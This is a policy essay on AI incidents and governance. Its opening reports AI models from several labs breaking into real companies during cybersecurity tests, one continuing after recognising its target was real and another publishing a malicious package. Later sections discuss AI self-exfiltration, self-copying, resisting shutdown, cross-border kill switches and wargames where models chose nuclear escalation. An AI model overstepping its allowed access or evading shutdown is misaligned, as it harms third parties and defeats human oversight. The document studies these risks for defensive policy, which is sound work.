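Nobody meant to attack anyone when models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into real companies during tests in the spring of 2026. Irregular, a security contractor, had set up exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company and retrieve secret information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. One fictional company also shared its name with a real website.

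Anthropic found its three incidents in July by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Google confirmed three break-ins in September, as reported in The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

| Model | What it did | When it saw signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Broke into the company with the matching name and reached several hundred rows of its data | Continued in all four runs |
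| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Decided that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model (Anthropic) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |
| Gemini (Google) | Broke into three companies, by guessing a password or using credentials it found online | Stopped, according to Google |

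The logs clearly show which models were involved, but the companies describe the cause differently. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that all the public disclosures concern one issue in one test scenario and are "not materially separate incidents". The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Irregular gave no total number, and that the same post linked internet access to "many different incidents by multiple organizations". Both descriptions could be true, because one fault can have many victims, and a government whose hospital was among them would count the victims rather than the faults.

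Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, attributes the incidents mainly to a failure to manage a supplier. That failure explains how the models reached the internet, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values, though it also says Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour. It admits that either it or the supplier could have checked the connection or monitored the tests, and it is making changes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google did not think its incidents warranted public disclosure, because they had not harmed the companies. All these accounts come from businesses with reputations to protect, which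 is a good reason for an outsider to examine the logs.

A model cannot pay damages, so a court would have to divide responsibility between the developer and the contractor. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the law professor Ryan Calo doubts that a criminal case against a developer would succeed, because prosecutors would have to prove at least recklessness. A civil negligence claim is more promising, and he expects foreseeability to be easier to prove now that such incidents have begun. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) still finds important gaps in liability, especially for developers.

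No state would normally be responsible for a private company's test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Because the institute is part of the British government, the test would probably be attributable to the United Kingdom under the rule on state organs, even though nobody ordered those actions. Whether Britain broke an international obligation would depend on whose systems the model entered and what it did there.

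### Could agents carry identification?

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes requiring AI agents to register before doing significant business. A registered agent would carry a credential linking it to a responsible person or company. The credential could be a digital signature that a website checks against a public register, much as browsers already check the identity of websites.

Attackers would not register their agents, and they could steal a credential as easily as an access key. A valid signature would show whose key an agent used, but not who was controlling the agent or which model it ran on. By the paper's own account, its other mechanisms do not work on an unregistered agent.

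Identification would be more useful for accidents. The two victims Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins, and the company needed several days to find and notify them. If test laboratories had to add an identifier to all traffic leaving their networks, a victim that did notice something would know whom to call. The network should add the identifier, since an escaped agent might leave it out. The rule would also have to cover supposedly isolated tests, because a laboratory that wrongly believes its test is sealed off may not think to add one.

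### An independent attribution body

Chesterman's proposed AI agency would have had its own forensic skills, and others have suggested a body solely for attribution. In 2017 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, proposed a consortium of independent experts that would investigate major cyberattacks and publish its findings. Governments would not run it, so none could veto a finding, but they would also have no duty to give it evidence.

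Experience with chemical weapons suggests that other states may act on a finding of responsibility even if the accused state rejects it. This partly answers the usual objection that states will not accept findings against themselves. In 2018, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted 82 to 24 to have its staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, over the opposition of Russia and Syria. Two years later, its investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine. Syria rejected the finding, but the members still suspended its voting rights in 2021.

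Chemical investigators, however, had witnesses, soil samples and bomb fragments. A body investigating AI incidents would depend on logs held by developers and governments, and a guilty government could refuse access. The body would therefore do best to report separately on the system, the operator and the state, give a confidence level for each, and say publicly who had withheld evidence. States might accept a finding that a certain model ran on certain servers, even if they would never accept a finding that they had ordered the action.

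This kind of limited finding would also suit the new channel between Washington and Beijing. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told Voice of America that a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. The two governments could identify the agent and the company running it without first agreeing on whether a state was to blame.

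Such a body would be of little help in a gradual loss of control, because there would be no culprit to identify. In a conflict between rival AI systems, its findings could later justify sanctions or compensation, but they would come too late to help a commander with ten minutes to decide whether to strike back.

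## How can an AI be shut down across borders?

Governments can stop a harmful AI system before they know who is to blame, but each can give orders only to operators in its own territory. The escaped agent described earlier had copies in four countries. If three of those countries delete their copies on Sunday and the fourth waits until Tuesday, the agent can spread back to them from the fourth on Monday.

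Emergency shutdown systems are standard in refineries and chemical plants, as Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji point out in *AI Kill Switches*. Shutting down an AI system takes more steps because it may run in several countries and resist being shut down. Most of these steps depend on agreements that governments have to make in advance.

### Seven steps

| Step | Who must act | What they must have agreed beforehand |
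|---|---|---|
| Detect | Developers, cloud providers, security agencies | Which signs to report, to whom and how fast |
| Confirm | Technical experts, ideally from two countries | How much evidence each measure requires |
| Decide | Ministers, or duty officers with pre-delegated authority | Who may order what, and for how long |
| Tell the others | National contact points | A standard message, and a way to prove that it is genuine |
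| Cut off computing or networks | Operators of data centres and networks | Legal power to give the order, lists of sites, protection from lawsuits for operators who obey |
| Verify | Operators, inspectors, foreign experts | What counts as proof, and who may look |
| Prevent a restart | Developers, cloud providers and every government involved | Conditions for reconnecting, and who must consent |

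Foreign governments may want to know who is behind an incident before they help to stop it. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on rogue AI agents, participants played a committee of the US National Security Council during a worldwide cyberattack, and proper attribution emerged as a key need for shaping international responses. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing to require only modest evidence for a request that causes little disruption and can be reversed, such as isolating ten servers for a day.

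### Who may give the order?

On 11 September 2001 Ben Sliney, on his first day as national operations manager of American air traffic control, ordered every aircraft over the United States to land at the nearest airport. He had asked about the limits of his authority when he took the job, and his manager had told him there were none. About 4,500 aircraft landed safely, and Canada took in more than 200 flights that could no longer enter American airspace. Airlines began flying again two days later, under new security rules.

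Few governments would give one official unlimited authority over their data centres, and they don't need to. A duty officer might be allowed to isolate listed servers or close a single data centre for up to 24 hours, provided she informs a minister within the first hour. The time limit makes this authority harder to abuse. Only a head of government should be able to cut the power to a city.

National governments are still debating legal powers to shut down AI. The British government rejected an amendment by Lord Clement-Jones that would have created a kill switch, because blocking access at home would not stop people from building or misusing models elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*. This is a good reason not to rely on one country's switch, but a government still needs the legal power to close data centres to do its part in a joint shutdown.

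In the United States, the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in late July 2026, would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage. On 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. An order to a developer would stop the copies it runs, wherever its customers are, but not copies running from stolen weights on somebody else's computers.

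China has more developed written plans for AI emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes a national emergency plan from February 2025 that lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September set four levels of severity for incidents at generative AI services and cover the response from preparation to recovery. Chinese rules still mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes.

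All of these are domestic measures. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that improvising a response from scratch would take too long in an AI crisis. It says institutions should have measures ready for particular situations, which states could use without waiting for a comprehensive treaty. For a joint shutdown, the most useful measure of this kind would be a short agreement on what a duty officer in one country may do at the request of a duty officer in another.

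### Sending the order and carrying it out

A forged shutdown order could close a country's data centres as effectively as an attack, and an AI system that can imitate a minister's voice might also fake an all-clear. Contact points therefore need to sign their messages with a secret digital key, and recipients need to check each signature against a matching public key that they received in person beforehand. The secret key should stay on a device without a network connection. Someone could still steal the key, so the recipient should also call back on a separate line. Neither the message nor the call should depend on the internet, which the shutdown may interrupt.

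RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that participants wanted communication channels and escalation thresholds agreed in advance. They also discussed whether to share intelligence only within small trusted groups or more broadly, perhaps even with potential adversaries. A shutdown request can avoid much of this dilemma because the recipient mainly needs the server addresses, a fingerprint of the files to look for and the time when everyone will act.

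Stopping the agent's own program may not be enough. Guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, summarised in Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, recommends being able to restrict an agent's network access and cut its links to the infrastructure that runs its model. Instructions the agent has already sent may still take effect. If it has ordered a payment, for example, somebody has to find and cancel that payment.

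Inspectors can check that a data centre has shut down by looking at its electricity meter, because its power use will have fallen sharply. It is harder to verify that no copy of the AI remains on any computer in the country, which no meter can show. Investigators will want to keep a sealed copy as evidence. Governments should agree how many of these copies may exist and where, or one of them could secretly keep a copy for its own use.

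Police have tried to prevent a restart before. In January 2021 authorities from eight countries took over the servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals used to spread other malware. German investigators had been working on the case since August 2018. In April 2021 police used the network's own update system to remove the program from victims' machines, but Emotet was back by November. People had to rebuild Emotet, whereas a capable AI system might restart itself and might not depend on central servers that police could take over.

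### Graduated measures and circuit breakers

Gruetzemacher thinks that when people could not recover from a loss of control, governments can only try to prevent it. For recoverable losses of control, he recommends different responses depending on whether the AI system is working against people.

In what he calls adversarial loss of control, governments should start with mild measures and move to harsher ones as necessary, with each step requiring approval at a higher level. They should keep every measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. For accidental loss of control, which arises from the way systems interact, he prefers automatic circuit breakers, which are easy to reset. Electricity grids and nuclear reactors already have them, so he expects them to meet little political resistance.

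He sorts both responses into three classes of severity.

| Class | Graduated measures (adversarial) | Circuit breakers (accidental) |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI | Automatic kill switches, sealed environments, points where a person must approve |
| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying computing power, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separation of national networks, emergency control of computing |
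| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns in several jurisdictions, cutting links between countries' infrastructure |

Whether they face an accident or an adversarial system, governments must remove the threat before they lift restrictions. After an accident, it may be enough to disable the mechanism that let the systems react to one another, then restart them in a "safe mode" for checks. An adversarial system may still be running in confinement and try to deceive the people removing it. If governments cannot be sure it is gone, they can leave some restrictions in place or replace the equipment, which would be enormously expensive.

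The distinction between adversarial and accidental incidents is hard to use in the first hour, when officials may not know which kind they face. They can start by isolating the affected servers, which suits both. Gruetzemacher's framework excludes detecting and confirming an incident, as well as most of the coordination between states, so it covers only part of a joint shutdown.

His rule for moving up a class could also cause dangerous delays. He suggests governments should impose a class of measures once the damage from the incident roughly equals the damage those measures would do. But an AI system that is quietly copying itself may do almost no damage until it is too late to stop it. Governments should instead compare the damage a measure would do with the harm they expect it to prevent.

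He comes closest to pre-delegated authority in an extreme emergency when he suggests that operators might need to shut down critical infrastructure by default if they cannot reach anyone in charge. Under that rule, an attacker could cause a national blackout by cutting a government's communications. The suggestion also conflicts with his warning that automatic measures are generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would do so much harm. A safer default would be to close listed data centres and leave the power on.

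### What do other plans add?

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. It recommends that governments track computing resources and that developers write escalation protocols and practise them regularly. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

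*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, grades events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to interrupt. "Deviation" causes some harm but falls short of a national emergency, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control means human extinction. Governments would mainly need joint shutdown for the bounded kind. But an escape could look like a deviation in its first hours, when it would be easiest to stop.

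Most of the playbook's advice is about limiting an AI system before anything goes wrong. It advises developers and users to decide whether a setting is too dangerous for the system, which tools it needs, and which actions it may take with them. These limits also make a later shutdown easier, because operators have much less to disconnect if an agent can reach only two databases.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI system in an emergency if it is only in data centres, but they do not know whether anyone could shut down one that had spread widely to personal computers. They rate inspections of data centres and restrictions on their use as highly ready, meaning that there are no technological hurdles. They give low readiness ratings to controls built into chips and to monitoring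 consumer computers.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue system had already spread around the world. He finds all three of the options he examines unreliable:

- Nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics through an electromagnetic pulse. Buildings would shield many computers, power grids could suffer massive damage, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.
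- A shutdown of the global internet would be very hard to achieve, because the network has few central points and many alternative routes. It would also only contain the AI system, and people would have to coordinate its removal without the internet.
- Specialised AI programs could hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. They do not exist yet, and one free enough to win might itself escape control.

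Vermeer therefore concludes that coordinating before a crisis is important because it would allow less damaging local, regional and national responses. He did not study those responses, so his doubts about global measures do not show that closing a few data centres would fail.

### A time budget

Suppose an AI agent copies itself from a laboratory to data centres in three other countries, and all four governments have contact points and a standard message ready. Ministers might have to approve every shutdown, or duty officers might have authority in advance to close listed data centres. In either case, the other three governments decide at the same time, so the wait for their decisions is only as long as the slowest one takes.

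| Step | Ministers decide | Duty officers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the first unauthorised copy | 60 | 60 |
| Confirm | 45 | 45 |
| First country decides | 240 | 10 |
| Tell the others | 20 | 20 |
| Slowest of the others decides | 360 | 15 |
| Cut off | 45 | 45 |
| Verify | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 830 minutes (13 h 50 min) | 255 minutes (4 h 15 min) |

The table leaves out preventing a restart, which may take months. When ministers decide, the two decisions take 600 of the 830 minutes, or 72%. Delegating authority in advance cuts the decisions to 25 minutes and the total to 255, a 69% reduction. Detection and verification then take longest. Every country has to delegate to achieve this, because if even one of the other three still waits for its minister, the total rises to 600 minutes.

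The one hour allowed for detection is probably the most optimistic number in the table. OpenAI took at least 44 days to discover that its agent had opened Medicare's files. With a delay that long, pre-delegated authority would shorten the total time by less than 1%. Faster decisions are useful only if someone is watching closely enough to raise the alarm.

### What would a shutdown cost?

Closing data centres interrupts every other service that runs in them. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that suddenly losing access to a model could disrupt work overnight at businesses that rely on it. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 gives some idea of the scale. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair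 many computers by hand, and some airlines took days to recover.

Shutting down networks would affect more people, since payments, traffic control and emergency services depend on them. Gruetzemacher expects that an interruption of several days could severely disrupt supply chains or even collapse them. Cutting the power would be worst, because it would also stop water pumps, refrigeration and medical equipment. Several people died in the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal in April 2025, even though engineers had restored nearly all of the supply by the next morning. Removing an AI system from a country's computers would probably take much longer.

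Gruetzemacher's answer is to make societies better able to bear a shutdown, with reserves of food and medicine and backup power. He argues that leaders will be more willing to act if they know that people can get through it. In expected-value terms, a shutdown is worthwhile if the probability that the threat is real, multiplied by the harm it would prevent, is greater than its cost. Suppose that cutting the power would prevent 100 units of harm and cost 20. Leaders would then need to be more than 20% sure that the threat was real. If reserves reduced the cost to 5 units, they would need to be only 5% sure, and they could act on earlier and weaker evidence. (They would also act on more false alarms.)

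These preparations would also help in a flood, a war or an ordinary cyberattack, which makes them easier to justify to voters who don't believe in rogue AI. But Gruetzemacher finds that no state has yet used research on feeding people after a catastrophe to make itself more resilient. He also hopes resilience would deter an AI system from attempting a takeover by making the outcome less certain. This is more speculative, and he acknowledges that a system might take large risks anyway if it knew its developers were about to replace it.

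### Would a capable AI act first?

The main objection to a coordinated shutdown is that an AI system capable of taking over would do so before governments could respond together. This is probably right for some systems. If a system could seize decisive power within minutes of escaping, no procedure that includes human decisions would stop it. States could then rely only on prevention and automatic cut-offs, and the system might disable the cut-offs first.

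But an escaped system may also need time. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period after a highly capable system escapes when it still depends on computers that people can identify, because it has not yet set up copies elsewhere. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, needed just under 13 hours to gain administrator access. In the invented budget, governments would have finished well within that time if their duty officers could decide, but not if they had to wait for ministers.

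Suppose an AI system starts in one data centre, the number it occupies doubles at a steady rate, and governments can close at most 100 at once. The system reaches 100 data centres after about 6.64 doublings. In the time budget, governments cut the system off after 770 minutes if ministers decide, so the shutdown works if each doubling takes at least about 116 minutes (770 ÷ 6.64). If duty officers decide, the cut-off comes after 195 minutes, and the shutdown works if each doubling takes at least about 29 minutes. Pre-delegated authority therefore lets governments stop a system that spreads about four times as fast, but not one that doubles every five minutes.

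A system that could spread slowly and avoid detection until it no longer depended on any particular data centre would be harder to deal with than this calculation suggests. According to HeadTopics' *Global AI Regulation and Control Measures Under Scrutiny*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, doubts that a kill switch would work reliably, especially if a model had copied itself to internet-connected household devices. Shutting down data centres would still deprive such a system of its best hardware, which might slow it enough for people to search the remaining devices.

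| Where the copies are | Spreads over days | Spreads over hours | Spreads within minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's data centres | Useful, even if ministers decide | Useful if duty officers can decide | Only automatic cut-offs could work |
| Known data centres in several countries | Useful if all the host countries take part | Useful if all of them have delegated authority | Probably too late |
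| Many personal devices | Slows the system while people remove copies | Slows it, but some copies will probably survive | Little use |

Joint shutdown is much less useful outside a fast takeover. In a gradual loss of control, there would be no clear moment to use it. In a conflict, a government is unlikely to switch off the systems defending it at its enemy's request. Two rivals could still use joint shutdown to stop an agent that had escaped from one of them, if they had agreed beforehand how to tell a genuine request from a trick.

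## How can rival states keep AI clashes from escalating?

Rival states' AI systems could start a war that neither government wants, even if every system follows its owner's instructions. One reason is speed. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns that combat may become too fast for people to control, and that competition may push both sides to let AI make decisions they would rather make themselves.

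AI also makes a rival's intent harder to judge. If a drone flies too close to a warship, the crew cannot tell whether anyone ordered it to. People can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but CNAS wrote in 2021 that no AI system could. Today's language models can make sense of such an order, but rival states cannot know how the models will interpret it.

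### From a close pass to a nuclear alert

The worst danger comes from systems that react to each other. In a hypothetical example, States A and B both claim a strait and patrol it with uncrewed boats.

| Time | What happens | The instruction behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A's boat is following B's boat when a swell carries it to within 200 metres | Stay close to foreign vessels |
| 2 seconds | B's boat jams the radio of A's boat | Jam any vessel within 200 metres |
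| 5 seconds | A's boat, cut off from its operators, turns on its targeting radar | Prepare for an attack if jammed |
| 10 seconds | B's shore battery detects the radar and fires on A's boat | Fire on any vessel that targets ours |
| 1 minute | A's cyber agent disables the battery's computer network | Disable any system that fires on us |
| 3 minutes | Some of B's missile-warning radars, which use the same network, go dark | None, since nobody in State A knew about the connection |
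| 10 minutes | An AI adviser gives B's president a list of options, including a nuclear alert | Suggest responses to an attack on our radars |

Nobody made a decision in the first three minutes, and the officers who wrote each instruction see it as defensive. B's president sees that somebody has blinded his radars just after a clash at sea, which is what he would expect before a nuclear attack. A's leaders see that B fired on a boat that had not fired at anyone. All the sensors were accurate, so better ones would not have helped.

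No telephone call could have interrupted the first minute. Only rules that both navies had built into their boats beforehand could have done that.

### Rules of the road

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often shadowed each other at close range and aimed their guns at each other. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. Under its main rules, the two navies

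- keep their ships far enough apart to avoid collisions, even when one is watching the other,
- do not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other's ships,
- show what they are doing with agreed flags, lights and sounds, for example when exercising with submarines, and
- give three to five days' notice of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft.

Naval attachés pass on complaints, and officers from both sides meet every year to review incidents. The agreement doesn't limit how many ships either side has or where they sail, so neither navy had to give up anything it valued highly. CNAS says the agreement is generally credited with reducing the risk of accidental escalation.

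Similar rules would have kept A's boat further away and its targeting radar off. But the 1972 agreement was written for crewed ships and aircraft. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* describes a Russian fighter that dumped fuel and flew in front of an American drone. This would have broken the agreement if the American aircraft had carried a pilot.

CNAS proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement. States would agree on how their autonomous systems behave near each other, notify one another of deployments in disputed areas, and possibly set up a hotline for incidents. One possible rule is that autonomous systems never fire first. Even if every state adopted it, a false reading could still make a system respond to an attack that wasn't happening.

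CNAS lists further measures that could accompany the agreement. States could mark autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals, so that a captain knows nobody is on board to respond to a warning. This works only if states mark their systems honestly, and no physical feature of a boat forces them to. Even honest markings could mislead, since operators have sometimes misunderstood what their own automated systems would do. States could also keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as demilitarised zones or airliner routes. This would help most in disputed areas, but a government that withdrew its drones from one might seem to be giving up its claim.

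*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the more basic objection that nobody can yet verify that an advanced model will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. It therefore concludes that states could not realistically enforce an arms control agreement if they used such models in their militaries today. This is a strong argument against relying on promises about how a model will reason, but a much weaker one against a rule on how close a boat may come, because any navy with radar can measure that distance without seeing the boat's code.

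States must also want to follow the rules during a conflict or crisis. Before the First World War, the laws of naval warfare required warships to follow certain procedures before sinking merchant ships. Submarines had to surface to do this, which exposed them to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. Scenario exercises described in War on the Rocks suggest that such measures may not work once a full-blown crisis has begun.

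The proposed agreement has received little attention, even though it could prevent a war. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether the agreement was feasible. At the resulting workshop, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than on all previous days combined. CNAS followed up with *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), on uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests building the agreement on existing US-China talks about maritime incidents.

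### Human control of nuclear weapons

CNAS suggests that people make every decision to launch nuclear weapons and that no uncrewed aircraft or submarine carry them. The first limit would rule out a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills the leadership. Leaders who are sure such a system will retaliate have less reason to launch in a hurry when a warning might be false. But automatic retaliation is how a malfunction leads to war in Critch's story.

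The United States and China eventually agreed on part of this, though their talks began badly. In 2023 presidents Biden and Xi authorised talks on the dangers of AI, which started in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to technology export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thought the Chinese saw any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap.

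Six months later, in Lima, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was probably easier because they had to give up so little. CNAS had predicted that states would mostly sign such a commitment if it already matched their practice, and that they would lose little if the other side cheated.

The commitment is also narrow. It is a statement by two leaders, without inspections, and it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Its wording would still allow AI to analyse radar data or draw up a president's options, so the Los Angeles Times goes too far in describing it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made some commitment to human control. Such control can still leave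 AI with influence over the decision, as in the invented crisis, where B's president would make the final choice from a list of options written by an AI.

### What do language models recommend in a crisis?

Several studies have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In an influential 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues tested five models. In each simulation, a single model ran all eight countries, choosing from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. All five models escalated at first.

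Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. In each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could be different. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The results were grim:

- At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, meaning all but one.
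- Neither side ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when losing badly.
- After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time.
- GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline and won none of them. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%.

Payne also simulated accidents by having the program occasionally replace a player's choice with a more aggressive one. The program told only that player. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, and opponents could not tell them from deliberate attacks. After one accidental escalation, a model's reasoning described the accident as possible cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. States may therefore find it hard to believe a rival's honest explanation of an accident, because a dishonest rival has reason to give the same one.

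The accidents also complicate the results. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened because the program had raised GPT-5.2's choice to the maximum. A LessWrong critique, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne's totals count these wars as the model's own behaviour. Payne explains this in the text, but a reader who sees only the charts could be misled.

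Jensen and colleagues used a much simpler test. They gave eight models 151 multiple-choice scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. On questions about how far to escalate, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of answers.

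One study finds nuclear use in 95% of games and another in under 2% of answers, a gap that arises partly because each game involves many choices. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices between the two players. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one (1 − 0.98³¹). The rest of the gap presumably comes from the competition, since Payne's models had an opponent to beat.

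For a government that wants advice, the models' inconsistency may be more worrying than their averages. All five answers to the same question agreed in only 43% of the escalation cases. In 24% of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. The models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this may reflect real differences in strategy.

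The language of the prompt can matter even more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models were told to advise a country that could destroy a defenceless opponent without risking retaliation. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. The set-up strongly favours launching, because victory is guaranteed and the models are told that the leadership expects to win. The percentages are therefore little evidence of how models would behave in a real crisis, but two allies could get opposite advice from the same model just because they asked in different languages.

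Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games produce data about models but tell us little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They think models escalate partly because the published literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and because governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. None of these studies can give the probability of a war, since they leave out the officers and politicians who might ignore the models' advice. Payne told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missiles, but that militaries already use these models to advise people. A government that uses models this way needs data about how they behave, though it should test the version it plans to use.

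Governments can also make their own models more cautious. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of the 2024 wargame with one small model. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, and making its output less random cut the score by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that it is too early to call for restrictions on military use. That seems too confident after a test of one small model. A rival also could not know whether a government had added the cautious instruction.

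### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists would rather prevent a dangerous AI project with threats than with rules. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's project before letting the rival build an AI that could dominate it. Since each side knows this, they argue, neither would try to build one. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

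The threatened measures get more severe in stages. A state would first spy on the project, then secretly interfere with training, then launch open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supply, and finally bomb them. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to explain these stages to each other in advance and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

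Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Researchers at RAND pointed out in 2025 that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while this strategy requires a state to strike first, at a project that has not yet harmed anyone. The threat is also harder to recognise than a missile launch, because an AI project approaches a dangerous level gradually. Better algorithms or training spread over many sites could take it there without visible new construction.

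Poor detection would make this strategy dangerous. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 foreign AI projects have crossed the line, and that an intelligence service correctly flags 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag 45 dangerous projects and 95 harmless ones. If it sabotaged them all, about two-thirds of its targets would be harmless projects, whose owners might well retaliate.

So deterrence by sabotage requires much the same things as cooperation. States need clear thresholds, because they can't avoid crossing a line they don't know about. They need reliable detection, and a rival that wanted to avoid an attack might have to let inspectors in. They also need open channels, so that an accused government can explain itself and an attacker can say where it will stop. The owner of a failed training run might even blame a rival for an ordinary bug. Scher and colleagues' draft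 treaty combines the two approaches by including inspections and permitting sabotage as a last resort.

Without these functions, cooperation usually breaks down into mistrust, whereas a policy of sabotage still leaves rival states' hackers inside each other's data centres, looking for ways to cause damage. A government that relies on deterrence therefore has at least as much reason to want a working hotline as one that relies on cooperation.

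### When nobody answers

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. The following June the two governments agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, because written messages are harder to misunderstand and give leaders time to think. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators sent test messages every hour. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier.

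The link proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American spy ship, during the Six-Day War. President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were only going to help the ship. A's president could likewise tell B's president within ten minutes that the attack on the shore battery had disabled the missile-warning radars by mistake, and that A's engineers were ready to help restore them.

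That assumes B's president answers the call. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats could not reach Chinese officials for hours. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that a hotline to China had rung for hours in an empty room a couple of times. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Two months later North Korea stopped answering South Korea's daily calls.

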